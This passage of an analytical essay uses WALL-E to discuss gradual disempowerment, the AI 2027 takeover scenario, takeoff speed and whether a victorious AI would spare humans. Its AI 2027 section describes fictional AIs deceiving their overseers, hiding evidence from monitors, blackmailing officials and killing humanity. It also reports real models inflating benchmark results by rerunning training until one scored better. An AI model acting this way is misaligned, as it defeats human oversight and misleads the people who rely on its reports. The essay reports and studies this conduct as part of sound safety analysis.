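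A reply in Grist points out that the 80 percent figure applies to people who live in the same environment. Height is also highly heritable, yet whole populations have grown taller on better food, so genes don't rule out a change like the one on the *Axiom*. But the reply doesn't address the film's jokes about passengers who fall over and can't get up, which rely on how the passengers look, whatever made them that way.

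The passengers come off better in the plot than in the jokes. Their thin ancestors ruined the Earth and left, and the fat passengers go home to repair it. Stanton also told Movie Mom that people can be "more robotic than machines", depending on how they live, and an essay in The Scholar & Feminist Online describes the same contrast between lifelike robots and thing-like humans. He could have made that point with thin passengers. Their loss of control depends on who steers the ship, and physically fit passengers would have no more say in where it went.

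### Why societies serve people, and why they might stop

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how real people could lose control this way. It argues that societies serve people for two reasons: people use votes and purchases to demand what they want, and the economy, culture and the state can't run without them. AI could weaken both, even if every system did what its owner asked and no AI ever planned a takeover.

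Companies pay people because they need workers, and they make things people want because workers spend their wages. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, wages and the spending they fund become a smaller part of the economy. Companies then have more reason to supply each other, or the machines, than to supply households. Shoppers still influence what companies make, but only in proportion to how much they spend.

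Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may grow richer while their share of wealth and influence shrinks. In the absolute case, they may be unable to meet their basic needs because they must compete for land and energy with buyers who can pay far more.

Culture has so far depended on human minds to survive, so a belief that ruins its followers tends to die out. The Shakers, an American religious sect that forbade sex, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have almost none today. AI systems can now write, select and pass on stories and ideas, and could increasingly do so for each other. A harmful idea might then spread widely even if its human followers were unhappy or died out.

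*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that this kind of loss is the hardest to resist. People can in principle notice that they have lost their jobs or political influence, but culture shapes the wants they judge it by, so a harmful change may feel like a change of taste. The passengers who switch to blue don't feel that they have lost anything. The argument is plausible but hard to test, because it can treat contentment as a symptom of the loss. It also goes too far if it means that nobody would notice, since parents often complain about what screens do to their children. People can compare two ways of life as long as they can still see both, as Mary does once her screen goes dark.

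Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator has to worry that the army might refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did the policing and paperwork, a government could ignore its citizens at much less risk to itself.

*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, compares this future with states that depend on oil revenue. It says that governments in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman have little incentive to look after their people and that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where most citizens have free health care and a fairly comfortable life but little say in government. These two countries are better evidence for a future like the *Axiom* than for one of general misery, because they suggest that a state can go on paying for people whose work it doesn't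 need, particularly if it wants to keep them quiet.

Norway also earns a lot from oil and remains a democracy. It had elections, parties and a capable civil service before it found the oil, so its citizens could decide what to do with the money. This supports the paper's advice to pass the tax before governments lose their reason to do so.

The captain has never seen a book, so he tries to give the manual spoken commands until AUTO opens the cover for him. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that institutions could lose their competence in the same way. Each time machines make a decision without people, the people get less practice at judging such decisions. Eventually they keep their votes and titles but no longer know enough to challenge the machines' decisions. Comfort makes this easier because each convenience is worth accepting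 on its own. No one on the *Axiom* had to ban walking, and the captain is surprised to learn that the ship has a jogging track.

### Objections to the argument

Technology has made most people better off for two centuries, even though every generation has worried about machines taking its work. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI may come to do nearly all tasks, whereas earlier machines took over some and made people more valuable at others. Railways similarly increased the demand for horses at first, because horses carried goods to and from the stations, but tractors and lorries then replaced them. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Many of the remaining horses lived well as pets, but their lives are poor evidence of what happened to the rest.

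People might also see the danger and agree to stop. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this because each step is small and profitable, and a company or country that holds back may lose to one that doesn't. Agreements to give up something profitable sometimes work, as when governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But scientists could measure that damage, and industry had substitutes. No instrument measures human influence, and the obvious substitute for AI workers is human workers, who cost more.

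*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real conversations with chatbots, suggests that the pressure might begin when people compete with teams of humans and AI assistants, which it predicts will happen before they compete with AI working alone. An employee would then have good reason to rely more on an assistant because a colleague already does. To judge whether such deference is harmful, the study looks for distorted beliefs or for value judgements that aren't really the person's own. By that standard, the captain gains from deferring to the computer about Earth, because it teaches him what he has been missing, although the same computer helps keep the other passengers from looking up.

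Governments, markets and public opinion can also restrain each other. For example, voters can demand a tax on AI companies to support people without work. Kulveit and colleagues answer that power in one of these systems can also be used to influence the others. Companies that no longer need workers can still pay for lobbying and shape what voters read. Whether these systems restrain or capture each other presumably depends on the country and on which happens first, as Norway's history suggests.

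That dependence on particulars is a weakness in the theory. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment, including this one, for bringing in society without explaining enough about how it works. It also notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The criticism seems fair, because the theory explains why governments would need citizens less, but not how quickly they would stop serving them, or why some would and others wouldn't.

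Reliance on machines also doesn't prove that people have lost control, since people often hand over decisions while keeping the ability to take them back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore sets a stricter test for permanent disempowerment: people must have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to ever regain it. The passengers of the *Axiom* meet the first condition but not the second, because the captain, who can barely stand, takes back control of the ship by flipping one switch.

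### Would the robots keep serving lunch?

A summary by BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses on AI safety, describes the future in the Kulveit paper as "essentially a human zoo". Zoo animals are fed, however, and Kulveit and colleagues see no guarantee that people would have even their basic needs met. They compare people's situation to that of "cattle in an industrial farm". Even this may be too hopeful, because a farmer needs the cattle and so has a reason to feed them. In *WALL-E*, the robots bring drinks to the passengers of the *Axiom* even though the passengers produce nothing.

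The film can assume this because its robots follow old orders and face no competition. No ship that spends less on its passengers is trying to take the *Axiom*'s fuel. To see what competition might do, suppose two economies run by machines start out the same size. The first gives 20 percent of its output to people who contribute nothing, and the second gives them 2 percent. Each reinvests the rest at a 10 percent annual return, so the first grows by 8 percent a year and the second by 9.8 percent.

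After a century, the generous economy is about 2,200 times its original size, and so is its people's average income if the population hasn't changed. But the lean economy is five times as large as the generous one. After seven hundred years, the length of the *Axiom*'s cruise, it would be more than 100,000 times as large. (Neither could grow for that long.) The people in the generous economy may live in luxury the whole time, as long as whoever controls the lean one never wants what they have. If that changes, they can hardly stop it from being taken.

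This makes the *Axiom* a poor model of disempowerment by competition. It is closer to the case in *The Veto Variable* (2026), which argues that a single AI that sincerely cares about human welfare could cause the same loss of control without any rivals. Suppose people sometimes make themselves worse off by overruling the AI. If the AI values their welfare but gives little weight to their authority, it would do better, by its own measure, to leave them the title of captain and make sure their orders had no effect. It would still have every reason to keep them comfortable. The humanoids in *With Folded Hands* reason in much the same way.

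AUTO is simpler than that, since it follows a dead man's instruction without considering anyone's welfare. But the captain's position is the same, and so is the reason nobody complains. People who lose only their influence may not find out until they want to change course, whereas people who lose their income usually notice and may act while they still have some influence.

The film also makes recovery easy. The off switch works, the Earth has begun to heal, and the passengers are brave as soon as somebody needs them. Stanton felt that half the audience at a test screening didn't believe this and expected the passengers to die out soon after landing. To reassure viewers, Pixar added an animated sequence over the closing credits in which the passengers learn to farm and build again, with the robots working beside them.

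## AI 2027 (2025): how researchers describe a fast takeover

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes people who lose control of the world within a few months and are as content as the passengers of the *Axiom*, who take centuries to lose control of their ship. The forecast follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month as its AI systems take over its research and then everything else. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. Yoshua Bengio, who had complained about the *Terminator* films, recommended it.

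### The argument for a fast takeoff

The story relies on an argument that the British mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good had worked with Alan Turing to break German codes, and he later advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and argued that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

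In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom treats the speed of a takeoff as the effort that goes into improving AI, divided by how hard AI is to improve. While people do the work, the effort grows slowly. Once AI does most of it, each improvement adds to the effort, so progress speeds up unless the problems get harder just as quickly. The first project to go through this may gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to take over the world.

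For example, suppose people need twelve months to build the first generation of an AI, and each generation doubles the speed of research. The table shows the months needed for each generation under three assumptions about how much harder each generation is to build than the last.

| Generation | Same work each time | Half as much work again | Three times the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
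| 2 | 6 | 9 | 18 |
| 3 | 3 | 6.8 | 27 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 5.1 | 40.5 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 3.8 | 60.8 |
| Total | 23 | 37 | 158 |

If each generation takes *d* times as much work as the one before, it takes *d* ÷ 2 times as long. Progress accelerates when *d* is below 2 and slows down when it is above 2, even though AI is doing more and more of the research. Most of the dispute over fast takeoff is about whether *d* is above or below 2 for AI research.

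The same example shows how one group could get too far ahead to stop. Suppose each generation takes the same amount of work, and a rival follows the same path three months behind. When the leader finishes its first generation, the rival has nearly finished its own. When the leader finishes its fifth, the rival is still building its third, and the leader's research runs eight times as fast. The rival is still three months behind, but that is now enough time for several generations. It could still catch up by stealing the leader's latest model, which is what Chinese intelligence plans to do in *AI 2027*.

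### What could slow it down

Kokotajlo and colleagues measure the feedback with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means OpenBrain makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without. The multiplier covers only progress from better algorithms, which account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which OpenBrain has to buy and install.

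AI 2027 accepts that a large speedup in research may not last. If human researchers would run out of good ideas in five to ten years, AI researchers working a hundred times as fast would run out in 18 to 37 days. A takeoff could therefore be very fast and still stop well short of superintelligence.

Experiments are another obstacle, because a machine that thinks faster still has to wait for them to run. If a project spends half its time thinking and half waiting for experiments, infinitely fast thinking would only double its speed. The AI would have to choose better experiments to speed it up further.

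Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more research labour it would take to double the pace of AI progress. The estimate assumes that algorithms and computing power each supply half of progress, and that computing power keeps growing at its old rate. Algorithms then have to improve three times as fast, since half of three plus half of one is two. If research labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, and only labour increases, that takes nine times the labour, because the rate of improvement grows with the square root of labour. Cotra allows for a range of four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

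New methods also have no effect until someone trains a model with them, which takes time. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added this delay to their forecasting model, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in its forecasts (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

### The race ending

By autumn 2027 in the story, OpenBrain depends on a system called Agent-4 for its research. The company trained it to follow a written list of goals and rules, but its actual goals are to grow and to keep producing impressive research. Some of the safety team suspect this, and a whistleblower leaks their memo to *The New York Times*. The public is furious, and the government sets up a committee to oversee the company.

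The worried researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, a Chinese company, is only two months behind. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. In an alternative ending, OpenBrain slows down and people stay in control. The authors wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them, and they don't recommend either ending.

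Agent-4's main job is now to design its successor, Agent-5. It has 300,000 copies working at sixty times human speed. Its makers failed to build a more capable system that shared their goals, and Agent-4 now faces the same problem. Because it isn't sure what all its own goals are, it gives Agent-5 a single goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4, and leaves the details for later. When people ask about the work, it makes its explanations needlessly confusing.

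OpenBrain uses older systems to watch Agent-5, but Agents 2 and 3 can't follow what it is doing, and Agent-4 is on its side. Agent-5 works out what evidence would alarm the committee and what would impress it. It makes sure no alarming evidence appears, and it offers profitable products, better power plants and a decisive lead over China. The Chinese government, frightened by its own researchers' warnings about misalignment, offers large concessions in exchange for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he agrees.

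By December, senior politicians, officials and generals spend hours a day talking to Agent-5, and its advice is excellent. It could perhaps attempt a coup, but people might still be able to shut it down, so it lobbies and trades favours instead. It resorts to something like blackmail only when it is sure nobody will catch it. The authors deliberately give it no power to hypnotise people through a screen. They think the plot would work even if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist.

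In *AI 2027*, the economy is booming and politics is becoming friendlier in December. That month is probably the last in which humans have any plausible chance of controlling their own future.

In 2028, people lose their jobs, but governments advised by Agent-5 manage the change so well that most are happy about it. People mock the safety researchers because the disasters they predicted haven't happened. The American and Chinese AIs each warn their own military about the other's weapons, and both countries build robot factories to keep up. DeepCent's AI recognises what Agent-5 is doing and makes a secret deal with it. The following year, the two countries sign a peace agreement that replaces both systems with a joint successor, Consensus-1. It is supposed to want both nations to flourish, but it inherits the goals of the two misaligned AIs.

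Colossus and Guardian merge in much the same way. People in both stories might have hoped to play one machine against the other, but each machine has more to gain from the other than from people.

At first, people live very well under Consensus-1, which has ended poverty and cured most diseases. They have a luxurious basic income and endless new entertainment. By 2030, Consensus-1's factories have filled the land that people gave it, and it needs the land where people live. It kills nearly everyone within hours and keeps copies of many of their brains "for future study or revival".

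The scenario ends with a kind of zoo. By 2035, the AI has bioengineered human-like creatures that are "to humans what corgis are to wolves". They sit in imitation offices all day, looking at reports on the AI's achievements and excitedly approving of everything. This satisfies some of Agent-4's drives, which it presumably acquired when its makers rewarded it for work they liked.

Tegmark's zookeeper keeps people much as it finds them. The AI in AI 2027 wants only human approval, so it breeds creatures that approve more reliably and need less of its attention. Butler expected people to benefit from domestication, but he said little about how breeders change dogs.

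### A takeover that looks like success

Consensus-1 and its predecessors avoid Skynet's mistake of attacking too early. They have almost certainly won by the end of 2027, about two months after the committee's vote, but they wait another two and a half years before attacking, until robots can replace people. Consensus-1 then needs only a few hours, compared with the thirty-two years Skynet fights after its first attack.

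Their motive is also less personal than Skynet's. Agent-5 sets out to remove threats to Agent-4, but by 2030 people are no longer much of a threat. Consensus-1 kills them because they are in the way of its factories, like the ants in Hawking's example.

Nobody in the story organises a resistance, because there is no visible enemy until the last day. Unlike Colossus, which tells Forbin that it has taken over, Agent-5 never announces its takeover. The people best placed to stop it are staff who write memos. Two committee members could have reversed the decision by changing their votes.

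The humanoids in *With Folded Hands* also gain control through good service, but their customers soon notice the locked doors. Under Consensus-1, people see only benefits, and they trust it more with each week that passes without treachery. Their trust should grow only slightly, because an AI waiting for a better moment would behave the same way.

Suppose people initially think their AI is equally likely to be trustworthy or treacherous. If a treacherous AI would have a 5 percent chance of revealing itself each week, a hundred weeks of peace and prosperity should raise their confidence that it is trustworthy to more than 99 percent. If a treacherous AI would be patient, with only a 0.1 percent chance of revealing itself each week, the same hundred weeks should raise their confidence to only about 52.5 percent.

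This reasoning can be unfair to a trustworthy AI, which could never prove itself trustworthy by behaving well. But there is other evidence. In the story, weaker systems flag some of Agent-4's lies while it is still designing its successor, and the safety team writes its memo before the committee votes. Developers can also test how an AI behaves when it thinks nobody is watching, or try to read its goals from its internal workings. That evidence is most useful early, before the system helps design the tests.

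### How the forecast has fared

The title makes the forecast sound more definite than it was. When the authors published it in April 2025, they considered 2027 the most likely year for AI to reach human level. Their medians, the dates by which they gave it a 50% chance of happening, were somewhat later.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 ran at roughly 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and later data raised the estimate to about 75 percent. The best score on a standard test of fixing software bugs was 74.5 percent by mid-2025, short of the predicted 85 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. Most of the scenario's descriptions also held up, including one of coding agents as impressive but unreliable. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own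 work, but they published the individual predictions and results for others to check.

The researchers also kept changing their dates. One of their milestones is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, his median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland also gave a one-in-ten chance that the milestone would come after October 2070.

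A larger revision followed in November, after METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the AI company Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. After eleven weeks with internal data and about fifteen interviews, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. This estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when the analysis included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

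Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4 percent, even in the most aggressive version of their model. They now expect AI that could replace a company's entire research staff to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

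The scenario and reality are therefore closer than they looked in February, but much of the new evidence is secret. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at released models could still argue for one jump and no lasting acceleration. The unreleased models make that argument hard to defend. The public in *AI 2027* is in a similar position and first hears of Agent-4 through a leak.

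METR's findings are relevant to the speed of research in the story, but they don't show whether a real system would deceive its makers as Agent-4 does, or whether a government would trust it so readily.

### The takeoff debate in late 2026

Experiments could slow a takeoff, so it matters whether AI can choose them well. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model interpreted the results. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same rules, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt on each problem.

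The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, so it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. That estimate has a wide uncertainty range, from 1.15 to 4.37. The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before that, but the quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

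Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' submissions for invention, which they defined as including at least one structural component that didn't exist in the literature. They found none. Sceptics can fairly cite this, but the human experts' submissions contained no inventions either. The problems may not have required any, since each came with a clear score and needed only one chip.

On four of the problems, two models also worked without seeing the score, as researchers often must. Their efficiency fell by roughly half, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance.

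When Jaffe and Sherburn put the three-month trend into the AI Futures Model, which Lifland and colleagues use for forecasting, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. They also applied their results to an economic model of when AI progress would sustain itself, a threshold much like the dividing line in the table above. If AI ran the entire laboratory, progress would sustain itself across most of the plausible range. If human researchers still took a third of the spending, it would do so only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30 percent of the budget. On these figures, the speed of takeoff depends heavily on whether AI takes over the last human jobs in the laboratory.

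*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch gave two models 3,000 hours of computing time each and asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. At comparable training times, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Newer models that already knew of the human method did better but still couldn't fully match it. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but say progress has been exceptionally fast.

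The two studies are compatible because models can be very efficient at searching for improvements when a score guides them and still be poor at inventing a new method. Epoch tested only one invention, and both models in its main test were older than Opus 5.5.

Both models in the Epoch test also exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 wrote in its private notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". People caught the practice by checking the work. Such checks slow research, so a company that trusted its AI more could move faster, as OpenBrain does with Agent-4.

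AI may also improve at some kinds of research before others. For example, deciding whether a proposed safety study is worth doing is partly a matter of judgement. Researchers at Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of proposals, using experienced safety researchers' preferences as the answers, and estimate that human researchers agree with those answers only 77 percent of the time. If AI improves fastest on work with a clear score, it could speed up the research that makes systems more powerful before it speeds up the research that makes them safe.

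Forecasters disagree about how to weigh all this. Naam's *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) set out a sceptic's case in September, several weeks before METR published its findings. Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) responds to a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like the progress Patel describes. Patel agrees that today's models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities, but still expects superintelligence by 2030.

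Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil doubts that the feedback loop would produce a true explosion, which would require AI to improve its use of a fixed supply of chips and data by many orders of magnitude before the gains ran out. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak to be confident, and gives about a 20 percent chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50 percent. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040.

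The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, gives a probability between theirs, but over a shorter period. In Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

Erdil's 20 percent is low only compared with the other estimates, and he and Kokotajlo agree that at either figure the risk is high enough to call for a plan, which nobody has yet. But they also disagree about how AIs would treat people they vastly outnumber and outthink, and about how well the good behavior of today's models predicts that treatment.

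## Would an AI that had taken over keep humans alive?

In *AI 2027*, the AI kills nearly everyone as soon as its robots can do without them, while Tegmark's equally powerful zookeeper keeps people as a curiosity. Researchers who think a takeover could happen disagree about which outcome is more likely. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect everyone to die, as they argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Paul Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt, who also work on preventing a takeover, think a large part of humanity could survive one.

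All four agree that an AI with complete power and no concern for people would kill them, probably as a side effect of industry so extensive that it makes the Earth uninhabitable. They disagree about how likely an AI is to have some concern for people, and about how much concern would be enough to keep them alive.

### Chickens, horses and pandas

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people are hardly ever the best means to anything an AI might want. On If Anyone Builds It, the website that accompanies their book, they imagine an AI that loves symmetry. Although people are symmetrical and make symmetrical things such as car wheels, the AI could get more symmetry by rearranging their atoms. Even if only human bodies could satisfy it, it would do better to clone the most symmetrical person alive and store the copies using few resources than to let eight billion less symmetrical people live freely.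 The example is partly an answer to Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of AI research who thought an AI that liked simplicity would love people because they are good at simplifying things.

Chickens show what can happen to animals that really are the best means to an end. Hens are the cheapest way to make eggs, so farmers keep billions of them alive, many in miserable conditions because that yields the most eggs for the money. Breeders have replaced the chickens of a thousand years ago with faster layers, and with meat birds whose breasts can grow too heavy for them to walk. Cattle farmers decide which animals may mate, and they may eventually stop keeping cattle at all, since several start-ups are trying to make beef without cows. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that some hens live in better conditions because some people care about hens, and that a desire for eggs would never have led to this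 better treatment.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) makes a more hopeful case for being useful to an AI. It describes a misaligned AI, much stronger than humanity, that chooses between trading with people and robbing them. If it takes everything they make, they flee, and its future income falls. If they can't flee, they can threaten to produce only enough to live on, which leaves nothing worth stealing. A patient AI would then have to pay in advance for goods it would otherwise have taken.

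This bargain depends on people making something that the AI couldn't get with fewer resources without them. Yudkowsky explains why trade may not protect them in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. The economist David Ricardo showed that a country can gain by trading with another that is worse at producing everything. But he assumed that both countries would continue to exist, and horses could still be sent to the glue factory once their work was worth less than their hay. Suppose a field can feed one worker or power machines that do the work of ten. An AI that leaves the field to the worker gives up the output of nine others, however low his wage.

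The 2025 essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that factory-farmed animals suffer because people extract something from them, while a mature superintelligence would have nothing to extract from humanity. If it kept people at all, it would therefore have no practical reason to treat them badly. This is a good answer to the comparison with factory-farmed chickens, but it doesn't explain why the AI would keep people.

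An AI might keep humans alive because it wanted to preserve nature, as people do when they save pandas. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would want this, and they think it might go badly if it did. People campaign for pandas, but the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog died out in obscurity. Many people would also like to alter some species. The screwworm fly, for example, lays its eggs in living animals, and the larvae eat their way out. With good enough technology, people might keep the fly but alter its larvae to anaesthetise their hosts or eat plants.

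An AI might find some human states of mind just as distasteful and keep a breed of people with "music or loneliness edited out of them". Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as an illustration rather than a prediction. In Tegmark's first route to the zookeeper scenario, the AI keeps people because it finds them entertaining. The possibility of editing people is a serious problem for that route, since an AI that could redesign them would have little reason to keep them as they were.

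### Musk's curious AI

Elon Musk hopes this kind of interest will protect humans. When he launched his company xAI in 2023, he proposed making AI safe by making it as curious and truthful as possible. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying that to a superintelligence, "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". He thought humanity was probably more interesting than all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined.

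Musk developed the argument in a February 2026 interview with Patel and John Collison. He said an AI that wants to understand the universe would want to see what becomes of people, and would find it "much less interesting to eliminate humanity than to see humanity grow and prosper". Killing people, he argued, would gain it only a minuscule number of extra robots, all much alike.

Patel asked whether people are the most interesting collection of atoms. Musk replied that they are more interesting than rocks, but Patel was comparing them with whatever else the AI could make from their atoms. Yudkowsky and Soares raise the same objection in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, part of *If Anyone Builds It*. They expect that an AI could build minds it would find more fascinating than human ones. They also doubt that it would feel curiosity, since a chess program wins without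 any passion for chess.

Musk's point about variety is harder to dismiss. If each additional robot adds less of interest than the last, an AI might reasonably prefer keeping humans to having slightly more robots. But it could satisfy that interest with a small population, or perhaps with detailed records. It might also be curious about how famine or solitude affects people, and being interested in a species doesn't rule out harming it. Scientists who were very interested in chimpanzees, for example, have infected them with hepatitis.

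In the same interview, Patel observed that people try to understand the universe without spreading chimpanzees across it, and Musk answered that people have at least made protected zones for them. Asked whether this was the best people could hope for, Musk said he thought xAI's model, Grok, would care about expanding human civilisation. He expects a good future to resemble Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which benevolent machines run a society of abundance.

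Musk used a similar comparison as a warning in 2018. According to Axios' *Elon Musk*, he said people could go the way of monkeys and end up in small pockets of the Earth. By 2026 he no longer thought people could control something vastly more intelligent than they are. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, concludes that Musk doesn't seem very concerned about whether people survive, provided that the AIs are conscious and intelligent. This is a little unfair to Musk, who told Patel he was "very pro-human" and wanted people to be "along for the ride", although that phrase could also describe passengers with no control, like those on the *Axiom*.

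### How little concern would be enough?

*But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) sets out the basic argument that an AI would drive humans extinct. An indifferent AI could burn the world's plants and animals for energy. It might also surround the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere) and leave the Earth to freeze. People who had built one superintelligence could also build another, and Soares thinks killing them would be easier than watching them forever.

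Christiano replied in the comments, guessing that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources by killing everyone. The main drawback of sparing people is that the AI has to expand slowly enough to keep the Earth habitable, which he thought might delay it by about a month. A rough calculation supports his range. If the expansion of the universe carries the reachable galaxies out of reach over ten billion years, an AI that sets out a month late loses about one part in 120 billion of them.

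A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. Christiano points out that people spend far more than that on preserving nature and even on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. An AI with similarly messy preferences might well spend as much on people. The researcher Carl Shulman added in the same discussion that the risk of a rival superintelligence does little to change this, because an AI society would have the resources to assign several superintelligent guards to every person.

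Yudkowsky's best-known reply compares the AI to the French billionaire Bernard Arnault. The Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. For an AI that has built a Dyson sphere, leaving a gap to let that light through would be like Arnault giving away $77 of his $170 billion. He can easily afford it, but he won't send $77 to a stranger just because the stranger asks. He also couldn't send $77 to every possible cause, because he would run out of money before the three billionth.

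This is a good answer to people who think the solar system is so big that a superintelligence wouldn't bother with the Earth. But it doesn't refute Christiano, whose argument assumes that the AI cares slightly about humans. Yudkowsky agrees that Arnault could spend the $77 if he wanted to, and says that nearly everything depends on whether he does want to. He adds that 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, would be enough to power every living human body.

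Yudkowsky thinks human kindness came from a series of accidents in human evolution. People had to trade favours, for example, and they lived among allies and used empathy to predict each other. A machine would have a different history, so he doesn't expect it to be kind. Christiano draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same list. He argues that if ten separate things each made people somewhat kinder, other minds will probably have some causes of kindness of their own.

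The disagreement is about whether each such cause can produce some kindness on its own or all of them must occur together. Suppose another kind of mind has a 10 percent chance of acquiring each of ten sources of kindness. If any one is enough for slight kindness, the chance that it has some is about 65 percent. If it needs all ten, the chance is one in ten billion. Christiano's reading seems more natural for slight kindness, since nothing on the list looks indispensable, but there is only one species to check it against.

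Training might also make AI kind, because companies reward their systems for treating people well and train them on the writing of people who are often kind. When a reader asked Soares whether the apparent kindness of language models counted against his view, he replied that a model's ability to predict how a caring person would sound is little evidence that it cares. Christiano concedes that developers keep training AI as it gets smarter, whereas evolution shaped people while they weren't very clever. If being kind reduced a system's reward in that training, the system would eventually stop being kind.

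### Caring about people in the wrong way

An AI that meant to be kind might still act in ways people would not call kind. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, supposes that an AI devotes a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". The AI might grant every wish without safeguards until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might govern people forever by the values of the 2020s, or copy their brains into a computer and let the first few who learned to control the computer become permanent dictators. Or it might count every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematodes because they are the most numerous.

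Christiano thinks this makes ordinary kindness sound much harder than it is. When creatures that can talk hate the help people propose, people usually try something else. The AI wouldn't need a complete theory of what is good for humanity to notice that people object to being killed. Soares answered that people might agree to each step of a change and still end up with an outcome they would have rejected at the start.

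After the exchange, Soares said he was somewhat more inclined to think that an unfriendly AI might keep people and warp them rather than kill them, with a chance of at least one in a thousand. He also told Christiano that he thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans. But he counts an AI that replaces people with an improved copy as having killed them, so part of the disagreement is about what counts as survival. The office creatures at the end of *AI 2027* would satisfy an AI that liked something rather like humans, but their existence does not help the humans they replaced.

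### Greenblatt's sum

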